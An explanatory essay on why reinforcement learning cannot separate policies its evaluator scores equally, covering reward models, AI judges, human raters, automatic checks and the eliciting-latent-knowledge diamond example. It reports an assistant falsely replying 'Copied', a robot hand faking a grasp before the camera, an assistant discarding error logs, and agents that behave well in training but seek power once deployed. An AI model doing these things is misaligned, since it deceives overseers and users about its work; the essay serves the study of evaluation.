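# Why training cannot choose among policies that its evaluator scores identically

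## What does it mean for two policies to get the same score?

In much of modern AI training, a model answers questions or carries out tasks, an evaluator scores each result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring results become more common. If two versions of a model would always receive the same scores, the scores cannot be the reason that training produced one and not the other. The reason must be something else, such as the model's state before scoring began, or chance. This matters most when the two versions differ in a way people care about, for instance when one answers with what it believes and the other with what its evaluator would believe.

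### One round of scored training

Developers begin making a language model by training a neural network to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

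Scoring happens afterwards, in the part of post-training called reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The feedback may come from human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one round of the standard training recipe roughly as follows. The developers give the model a prompt, and it generates several answers. An evaluator scores each answer. An update to the weights then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

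The update depends on differences between scores. Suppose the model gives four answers to a question and the evaluator scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. One common family of algorithms subtracts the group's average, here 0.5, from each score (some versions also divide by the spread). The update then raises the probability of the two good answers, which are now at +0.5, and lowers the probability of the two bad ones, which are at −0.5. If all four answers had scored 1, every difference would have been zero, and the scores would not have changed the model.

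Four terms recur from here on. A *policy* is the rule by which a model turns each input into an output or, more exactly, into probabilities over possible outputs. An *evaluator* is whatever assigns the scores: a human rater, an AI judge, an automatic check, or a reward model, which is a network that developers train on people's choices so that it can stand in for those people. The *score*, or reward, is the number that the evaluator gives an output. The *expected score* of a policy π is its average over the training inputs:

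J(π) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is an input from the training set, y is the policy's output for x, and r(x, y) is the evaluator's score for that output. E is the average over the choice of input and the policy's randomness. In older reinforcement learning, with robots and video games, the quantity inside the average is a sum of rewards over many steps. For a chatbot, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer usually make up the whole episode, so the sum has a single term. If the evaluator gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy that answers each question correctly four times in five has J(π) = 0.8.

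### The equal-score class

For a given evaluator and set of training inputs, an *equal-score class* is a set of policies that all receive the same expected score on each input. These policies therefore also have the same J, whatever the mix of inputs.

Two policies can have the same average score J even if the evaluator scores them differently on individual questions. For example, a policy that passes only the algebra questions and one that passes only the geometry questions may both have J = 0.5. This can't happen with a perfect average. If no output can score more than 1, a policy can average 1 only if every output it gives scores 1, so all policies with a perfect average get the same score on every question and belong to one class.

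The class of policies with the top score is usually very large. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines this for pass/fail evaluators, the kind that developers use for mathematics and code. His toy example has five possible outputs, of which the first three pass. The starting model gives the five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so its expected score is 0.5. A policy that always gives the first output has an expected score of 1. So does a policy that gives the three passing outputs with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, as does any other policy that divides all its probability among those three. Whenever at least two outputs pass, infinitely many policies have a perfect expected score.

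Exactly equal scores are partly an idealisation. Two policies can easily tie under a pass/fail checker, but a learned reward model returns decimals that seldom match to the last digit, and even small differences affect training.

### Two ways to tie

Policies can be in the same class for two different reasons. In the table below, an assistant is trained on three inputs, and a rater gives 1 for a reply that looks right and 0 otherwise. The rater reads the replies but cannot see the backup disk. Scores are in brackets. The last question has no scores because it never came up in training.

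| Input | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "What is 17 + 25?" | "42" (1) | "42" (1) | "42" (1) |
| Training: "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Canberra" (1) | "Canberra" (1) | "Canberra" (1) |
| Training: "Copy the report to the backup disk." | copies it, replies "Copied" (1) | copies it, replies "Copied" (1) | copies nothing, replies "Copied" (1) |
| Unseen: "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" | "Astana" | "Almaty" | "Astana" |
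| Expected score J | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policies A and B have a *coverage tie* because they behave the same on every training input and differ only on a question that isn't in the training set. Policies A and C have a *blindness tie*. They behave differently on the third training input, but the rater doesn't check the aspect of their behavior that differs.

Different changes break the two ties. If the rater is given a listing of the backup disk, policy C's expected score drops to 2/3, while A and B remain tied. No evaluator could separate A from B on these three inputs, because the two policies behave identically on them. Adding the Kazakhstan question to the training set lowers B's score to 3/4, while A and C remain tied.

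*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines behavioural equivalence in a way that fits the coverage tie, though the paper is about testing models, not training them. Under this definition, two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a test if they give the same probabilities to everything the test could record. If the test records full transcripts, equivalent hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the test. They may still differ without limit on any interaction that the test leaves out.

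Coverage ties can also hold between models with very different aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. Under the essay's simplified picture of training, three kinds of agent all do as well as possible: one that wants reward for its own sake, one that seeks a high score so that it will be put into use and can pursue some distant goal there, and one with no overall aim but a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to earn full marks. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that all of these motivations lead to the same behaviour during training. Behaviour can differ afterwards, because the agent with the distant goal has reason to gather power once it is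 in use, while the patchwork might simply carry on as before. The essay acknowledges that the tie may be imperfect in practice, since an agent with a distant goal could take risks that reduce its reward.

For blindness ties, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, supply the mathematics. Write s for everything that happens in one run of a task, and O(s) for the part that the evaluator observes. From O(s) the evaluator forms a belief B about what may have happened, and rates the run by the average worth of those possibilities:

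G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum goes over every run s′ that might have taken place, and G(s′) is what that run is really worth. The actual run s enters the right-hand side only through O(s). If two runs look the same, they must therefore get the same rating, even if one is worth a great deal and the other nothing. This holds for any beliefs at all, including perfectly reasonable ones, so a blindness tie need not involve a careless evaluator. (Lang and colleagues write J_obs for a policy's average rating, which corresponds to J(π) above, and keep plain J for its average true worth.)

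Sometimes two policies tie because the evaluator receives the information that distinguishes them but doesn't use it in the score. Dymetman's perfect policies tie in this way, because the checker receives the actual output but scores only whether it passes. Most ties of this sort are harmless, as when "42" and "The answer is 42" earn the same mark.

### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

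In an early and much-cited case, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a written goal. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, marked them as equally good, or declined to compare them. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to score highly on the reward model.

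OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object on video. In the notation above, the real grasp and the apparent one are two runs with very nearly the same O(s).

The method carries such a tie from the person into the reward model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the reward model's total scores for two clips. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

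exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the person marks the clips as equally good, training pulls this probability towards one half, and it equals one half exactly when R₁ = R₂. A person who cannot tell the clips apart and picks at random has the same effect on average. The reward model in this system takes the agent's observations and actions as input, not the video. That input may well have contained enough information to distinguish a real grasp from a fake one, but the human judgments did not train the model to use it.

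It is hard to say how exact the tie was, because the post reports no ratings of real grasps beside fake ones. Clumsy attempts at a real grasp probably looked worse than a well-placed hand, so the fake would have scored higher than those attempts. The tie is between the fake and a *successful* grasp, and the score did not reward the robot for switching from one to the other.

OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the raters judge depth and made the two runs look different.

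### When the bad policy scores higher

A tie differs from the more common worry about scored training, which is that the evaluator will give a bad policy a *higher* score than a good one. Lambert discusses that failure as over-optimization. A reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model trained hard against it can drift towards outputs that score well on the proxy but aren't what people want. Training then favors the worse policy, and more training makes the problem worse. When two policies tie, further training on the same scores doesn't push the model towards either one.

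An example from Lang and colleagues shows both failures. An assistant tries to install graphics drivers on a user's computer, and the installation fails. In one run, the error messages appear in the log. In another, the assistant redirects them to /dev/null, which discards them. A person who takes a clean log as a good sign rates the second run higher, so a bad policy outscores a better one and training teaches the assistant to hide errors. But the log would also be clean if the assistant had left the system untouched. The person therefore gives the concealed failure and the untouched system the same score, whether they read clean logs with optimism or with suspicion.

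Correcting an evaluator that ranks policies wrongly can leave them tied. In the coding example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some of the tests are mistaken. The developers intended an agent that cares only about passing the correct tests, but it scores lower than one that will pass any test by any means. If the developers remove every mistaken test and correct the reward model, the intended agent earns full marks. The agent that wants only reward and the one with the distant goal also earn full marks, because all three write the same code on the remaining tests.

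## Why can the score not choose between them?

Let P and Q be any two policies in one equal-score class. The argument that the score cannot choose between them has three premises.

1. The evaluator affects training only through the scores it gives to outputs on the training inputs.
2. On each of those inputs, P and Q have the same expected score.
3. A method of selection that uses nothing but expected scores must treat policies with the same expected scores alike.

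Conclusion: if training produces P and not Q, something other than their scores decided the matter.

The third premise depends on a symmetry. Suppose that policies P and Q both score 1 on each of three training inputs, and that someone has to choose between them using only this record. Swapping the names, so that the policy called P is now called Q and vice versa, leaves the record unchanged, with three 1s beside each name. A person who chose P before the swap and applies the same method again will choose P again, but P is now the other policy. The choice therefore depended on the name, because the scores did not differ.

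In real training, nobody reads such a record. The weights change a little at a time, so the model passes through many intermediate policies, and their scores can differ even if P and Q score the same. The scores of clumsier attempts may have led the robot hand to its fake grasp in this way, even though the fake scored the same as a successful grasp. The conclusion therefore applies only to the scores of P and Q themselves, and which of the two training reaches can still depend on the scores of the policies along the way. That path depends on where the model started and what it happened to try.

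### The flat objective

For a pass/fail evaluator, the tie has a simple mathematical form. On an input x, a policy's expected score is the total probability that it gives to passing outputs:

J(π, x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over the outputs y that pass

If a policy moves 0.1 of its probability from a failing output to a passing one, the sum rises by 0.1. If it moves 0.1 from one passing output to another, one term falls by 0.1, another rises by 0.1, and the sum doesn't change. This is why the perfect policies in Dymetman's toy example tied, however they divided their probability among the passing outputs. The paper describes the objective as flat over the infinite set of such policies and notes that the objective gives no basis for preferring any of them.

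In the backup example, a policy that replies "Copied" every time but copies the report in only seven runs out of ten gets the same score as one that always copies it and one that never does. Training can stop at any mixture of copying and not copying. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this in general for the objectives that developers use with automatic checkers. Once a policy puts all its probability on outputs that pass, the objective gives no signal for moving to another such policy. The path optimization happens to take then determines where the model ends up.

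Pass/fail scoring is the clearest case, but the same holds for any score whose highest value two or more outputs share. If only one output has the top score, the only optimal policy is to give that output every time. Dymetman notes that once a second output matches it, there are infinitely many optimal policies. Xu (2025) explains in *The Policy Cliff* that a score determines a set of optimal policies, and a separate rule has to select one of them. A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, can supply such a rule, but then the reference model determines the choice, not the evaluator.

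Coverage ties occur because a question outside the training set contributes no term to J, so J is the same however a policy would answer it.

### Would longer or stronger training help?

Developers who suspect a tie might train for longer, add inputs of the same kind, use a larger model, rescale the score, or switch to an optimizer that is better at finding high-scoring weights. Of these changes, only adding inputs can break a tie, and only if it is a coverage tie.

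Further training applies the same evaluator to the same inputs, so P and Q still score the same after a million more steps. But the model may keep changing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. When two outcomes earn the same reward, and that reward is above the learner's current average, the more likely outcome gets the larger update, so its lead grows as training continues.

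Adding inputs can break a coverage tie, as the Kazakhstan question did, if one of them brings out the difference between the policies and the evaluator scores that difference. The number needed depends on how rare the difference is. If P and Q answer differently on one input in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 fresh inputs has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of missing every such input, while a batch of 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. But if P and Q differ only on a kind of input that developers never draw, such as a task that comes up only after the model is deployed, adding ordinary inputs will not reveal the difference. Adding more inputs of the same kind also cannot break a blindness tie.

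Using a larger model changes neither the evaluator nor the inputs, so both kinds of tie remain. Training may reach a different member of the class, and the class may grow, since a large network can implement policies that a small one cannot. Extra capacity also doesn't ensure that training finds a particular member. In one of Dymetman's toy experiments, the model could represent the policy that keeps the base model's proportions among passing outputs, and the objective included a weak KL penalty that favoured a policy very close to it. Training from the base model still produced a policy concentrated almost entirely on a single output. Starting from a solution trained under a stronger penalty reduced this concentration substantially, so the result depended on the path training took.

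Rescaling cannot separate two outputs that score the same. If both score 0.8, doubling gives both 1.6, and subtracting 1 gives both −0.2. Squaring can separate some policies whose average scores tie. For example, a policy that scores 0.5 every time and one that scores 0 and 1 equally often both average 0.5, but their squared scores average 0.25 and 0.5. Squaring works here because the individual scores already differed. If every output of both policies gets the same score, no formula applied to the scores will separate the policies.

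Even a perfect optimizer would return just one of the policies with the highest possible score, and the score would not determine which. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves a related result for a model that trains without an answer key and earns reward when its answers to a question agree with one another. If the updates are free of sampling noise, neither the learning rate nor the way common optimizers scale each weight's update changes the points at which training can come to rest. The proof leaves out momentum, which carries earlier updates into later ones. A different optimizer may still take the model to a different resting point, but the evaluator does not cause that difference.

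### What "arbitrary" means here

The outcome of a tie is arbitrary only in the sense that the evaluator does not guide it. The outcome need not be random or unpredictable, and training need not divide probability evenly among the tied options.

Lochab and colleagues ran a small test in which a model chose among 20 outputs, three of which passed and earned the same score. One of the three came to dominate in every run, even though the score did not favor it over the other two. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the output that started as most likely dominated in all five runs, and the same happened when the ratio was only 1.5:1.2:1. When the three started with equal probabilities, the winner varied across the five runs, with one output dominating in three and the other two in one each.

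Every run used the same evaluator. When the two outputs started with unequal probabilities, those probabilities determined which one won, so anyone who knew them could have predicted the winner. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, the winner depended on which one the model happened to sample more often early on, and the probabilities never stayed equal.

Hwang and Hwang prove a similar regularity for their agreement reward. An answer earns more under this reward only by being more popular. Its content has no effect, so swapping the names of two answers leaves the scoring rule unchanged. Unless another term in the training pushes hard enough for variety, the answer that was most likely at the start wins from almost every starting point, whether or not it is correct. In this mathematical model, a policy that begins with 40 percent of its probability on a wrong answer and 35 percent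 on the right one will settle on the wrong one.

### Why a tie gives no probability of a bad outcome

The argument rules out the score as the reason training produces one policy rather than the other. It does not show how strong the other causes are, and they may strongly favour the good policy, strongly favour the bad one, or roughly balance. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* says that a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims behaves in training just like one that really shares them, and treats how likely training is to produce the pretending model as a separate question.

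Symmetry justifies giving tied policies equal chances only if the starting model and the learning algorithm also treat them alike. Lochab and colleagues tested such a case, in which each of the three passing outputs started with a one-in-three chance. Pretraining is unlikely to leave a real language model so evenly balanced.

Equal shares also depend on how one divides the class. If it contains one honest policy and one that says what its evaluator would believe, each gets half. If the second is split into 99 versions, each with a slightly different picture of the evaluator, the honest policy's share falls to one in a hundred, though the training has not changed. Arguments that count bad policies against good ones have the same problem. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a reader objects that such arguments are invalid unless they account for what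 neural networks tend to learn.

### What scored training can instill

Developers may want a model to have a certain property, such as actually doing the tasks it reports as done. If some top-scoring policies have that property and others lack it, a top score does not guarantee it. Scored training can therefore instill the property reliably only if the evaluator detects it or something else favours it.

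An evaluator that checks only the final answers to long multiplications can still detect indirectly whether a policy calculates. With enough fresh problems, a policy that doesn't calculate will get some of them wrong, so every top-scoring policy must calculate somehow. But this check doesn't constrain the working that the model writes out. Xu argues that a reward for the final answer alone leaves the reasoning unspecified, so a model may reach the answer by a shortcut and then compose a plausible justification for it.

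Adding even a small second reward can break some ties. Xu's examples include a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty for long-windedness. These work because an evaluator can easily tell which outputs qualify. A bonus for reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer would not help if the evaluator gave the same bonus to reasoning composed afterwards.

If something other than the score favours the property, scored training may leave it in place. An assistant that starts out truthfully reporting which files it copied loses no score by continuing to do so. It would also lose none by stopping, so if later training on other tasks happened to weaken the habit, training on these scores would not restore it.

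Developers also cannot find out which policy they have by checking the score again. Testing has a similar limit. Santos-Grueiro proves that if a model can behave differently when it detects a test, finite evidence of good behaviour shows only that the model is one of a class of policies that would all have passed, not which one it is.

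## Which differences do human raters, reward models and AI judges miss?

Human raters, reward models, AI judges and automatic checks observe different things, so they confuse different policies.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes two reasons why an evaluator may miss a failure. The blindness is structural if no calculation on the available signals could reveal the failure. It is incidental if an available signal would reveal the failure but no check uses it. In the backup example, a rater who sees only the assistant's replies is structurally blind to whether the assistant copied the report. If the rater could open a folder containing a listing of the disk but never does, the blindness is incidental, and telling the rater to open the folder would remove it.

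Policies that differ only in how often they answer truthfully tie when raters approve true and false answers at the same rate, so raters can make many errors without causing a tie. Suppose they approve 75 percent of true answers and 25 percent of false ones. They are wrong a quarter of the time, but true answers still score higher on average, so training favors them. An overall error rate can hide a tie on some questions, because raters may do well on most questions but be unable to tell true answers from false ones on the rest.

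### Human raters

Human raters see the question, the answer and whatever else the developers show them. They can look things up, but only for as long as the task allows, and many are not experts in the subject.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how well human raters check facts. Their test set had 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each with a reference verdict from high-quality raters. They recruited 475 people through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, selecting them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Without AI help, these people judged 75.1 percent of the sentences correctly.

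Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6 percent of the time. If five raters each erred independently a quarter of the time, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to misjudge the same sentences. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't catch a false sentence that nearly all of them accept. A policy that asserts such a sentence scores about as well as one that asserts a true sentence.

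Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments. Although they missed most of the errors, a score based on their agreement would still have favored the correct assessments by 34 percentage points.

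Some differences don't show up in the text that raters read. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) concerns AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then don't. Ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell, from the text alone, which responses had complied. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 that had. The study was small, and the task was deliberately hard. But more careful reading might not have helped much, since a model can describe a process the same way whether or not it followed it.

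Raters' expectations also matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies of simple aids for evaluators who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The aids gave no overall advantage, though in one study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the cases where the model was wrong. The researchers also reanalyzed earlier, more hopeful results and found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

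### Reward models

A standard reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the answer. Developers fit it to raters' comparisons, but the fitting can lose distinctions that the raters made and add others that they didn't. The policies it scores identically may therefore differ from the ones the raters can't tell apart.

Distinctions can get lost because each comparison records only which answer won. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the reward model receives a single signal. Suppose the winning answers are usually both correct and neatly laid out. A reward model that tracks layout will then fit the comparisons almost as well as one that tracks correctness, so the two nearly tie in the reward model's own training.

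In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on correct solutions to mathematics problems and on copies in which only the final answer had been changed to a wrong one, using 100 examples from each of seven datasets. A standard reward model gave the wrong version a lower score in 65.0 percent of cases and an equal or higher score in the other 35 percent. InfoRM, an alternative design meant to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, scored the wrong version lower in only 29.1 percent of cases, so it may have discarded relevant information too. The researchers' own design scored it lower in 86.1 percent.

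Errors that arise naturally may be harder to detect than a wrong final answer inserted after correct working, because the inserted answer contradicts the working. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, offers some evidence of this for factual errors. Reward models did worst when the inaccurate answers contained only mistakes that language models had made unprompted, and better when the language models had been told to insert subtle errors.

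When a reward model can't detect the difference that matters, an irrelevant one can decide the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the concise correct answer over the incorrect one. But it picked the padded correct answer over the incorrect one at a high rate, so length had decided the choice. The higher rate looked like an improvement only because the long answers in the test were correct.

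Several newer reward models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias. They tended to penalize padding, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without an opening admission of doubt than with one. When the correct answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

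In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether biases like these come from the raters by comparing reward models' choices with people's on the same pairs of answers. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

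The training data suggest how this could happen. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers had jargon, annotators picked that answer 54.4 percent of the time. Other qualities of those answers may explain this slight preference, but a reward model can still learn a rule that favors jargon. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with being chosen at +0.36 on average for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

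A reward model and its raters can each miss differences between policies that the other detects. For example, the reward model may give the same score to a right answer and a wrong one that the raters can tell apart, or a higher score to the longer of two answers that the raters consider equally good. Removing one such bias doesn't necessarily bring the scores back in line with the raters' judgment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single feature can shift training pressure to others, and that when length is corrected, the most likely substitutes are flattery and expressed confidence.

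### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates an answer, often without a reference answer to compare it with. It may draw on far more knowledge than a typical rater. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI judge with a search engine correctly judged 87.7 percent of the sentences. But an AI judge has often been trained on much the same text as the model it judges, so the two may make the same mistakes.

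Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this affects scores. They define the similarity of two models as their agreement beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, take two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same option about 65 percent of the time. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, κ is about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their top choices.)

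The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult exam-style questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to a judge, the more of its answers that judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 percent of answers correct for a smaller model in its own family and 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent.

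Shared wrong answers help to explain such results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. If a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and its own is wrong, it will accept a matching wrong answer and reject the right one. This is worse than scoring the two equally, because training then favors the wrong answer. Equal scores arise when the judge has no firm answer of its own and accepts any plausible one.

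A model is especially likely to miss errors when it checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, the odds that a model misjudged its own answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Using a different model as the verifier helps, but less so if the two models are alike. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied 37 models and found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own. Checking worked best in mathematics and logic, and less well in factual recall, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it.

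Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more capable models make more similar errors, even when the models come from different companies. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but it may share a larger fraction of them with the policy.

A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it will notice a particular difference. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether AI judges could pick a correct formal mathematical proof over a flawed one. One judge, CompassJudger-14B, chose correctly in every pair where the flawed proof contained inserted Python code, but in only 2 percent of pairs where the flawed proof was wordy. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest general-purpose model tested, chose correctly in 46 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the type of flaw.

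### Automatic checks

An automatic check examines only what its author programmed it to examine. A unit test, for instance, runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If a test runs a sorting function on three lists, a function that can sort any list gets the same score as one that only stores the answers for those three. A function that sorts correctly but also deletes a file gets that score too, unless the test checks for missing files.

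A mathematics checker has to recognize the same answer in different notations. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several checkers on answers equivalent to the correct one. In one category, one checker rejected 50.0 percent of 15,704 equivalent answers, while another rejected 4.4 percent of the same set. Two policies that are equally good at mathematics could score very differently under the first checker because of how they write their answers. The checkers also accepted 16.0 percent of answers that were off by one, giving them exactly the same score as a right answer.

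A stricter check rejects more good answers, while a looser one accepts more bad ones. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, a check that required the reference answer word for word rejected about 47 percent of the responses that the full scoring process accepted.

A looser rule can create ties. *SanSi* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward treated an answer with one extra word as the same answer, provided that the shorter form had at least two words, so it could not favor the shorter form. Answers grew from an average of 2.6 words before training to 3.6 words with one version of the reward and 5.5 with another. With the second version, the share of answers that a grader judged correct barely changed, from 37.0 to 37.5 percent, but exact matches with the reference answers fell from 32.5 to 9.6 percent. The tie explains why the reward did not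 stop the answers from growing, but not why they grew.

### Combining evaluators

If each evaluator misses something different, using several should break more ties, but how many depends on how developers combine the scores. Suppose an assistant tries to fix a bug and reports what it did. The fix may work or fail, and the report may be clear or unclear and true or false, which makes eight kinds of answer.

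A tester runs the program and reads the report but cannot tell whether the report is true. The tester gives 2 points if the fix works and 1 if the report is clear. An auditor reads the report and a log of the assistant's actions but cannot run the program. The auditor gives 2 points if the report is true and 1 if it is clear.

| Fix works | Report clear | Report true | Tester | Auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
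| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each evaluator alone confuses four pairs of answers, but their two scores together distinguish all eight answers. Training usually needs a single number, though, and adding the two scores gives only four different totals. A working fix with a clear but false report ties with a working fix whose report is true but unclear, even though the tester and the auditor each scored those two answers differently. The best answer, a working fix with a clear and true report, still has the highest total, so these ties do no harm if the assistant can reliably produce it. They matter when the assistant can manage only two of those three qualities.

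Doubling the tester's score before adding would give all eight kinds different totals, but it would break the tie in favor of the false report. The working fix with the clear, false report would get 7 points, and the one with the unclear, true report would get 6.

The example also assumes that the evaluators observe different features, and panels of AI judges often fall short of this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

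n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same level of correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. On 51 items all nine judges were wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer.

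Judges of a different design may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. On the wrong verdicts in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. Letting a decision model handle the cases it was sure of and passing the rest to an ordinary judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

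The differences between people and AI judges may be more useful for catching errors. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI judge's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human majority. On the 280 sentences that went to people, the AI judge would have been right 60.5 percent of the time, while the people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 percent with the AI judge alone to 89.3 percent.

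## Why do an honest reporter and a human-pleasing reporter tie?

Even a careful combination of evaluators will miss some facts. A *hidden fact* is one that the evaluator can neither observe nor infer, though the model may know it. The natural way to learn such a fact is to ask the model, so developers would like to train it to answer honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond to explain why the obvious way to train for honesty results in a tie between an honest reporter and a human-pleasing one.

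### The diamond in the vault

The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop a robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

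Some sequences are simple enough for the owner to follow. Others are so complicated that the owner can judge them only by the predicted video, which can be misleading. A sequence might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or the diamond might be gone while the camera still shows it.

The predictor has to account for tampering to get the video right. If a thief is going to hang a picture in front of the camera, a predictor that missed the picture would wrongly expect the video to show an empty pedestal. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't formally define knowledge and rely on clear cases like this one.

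The developers therefore add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

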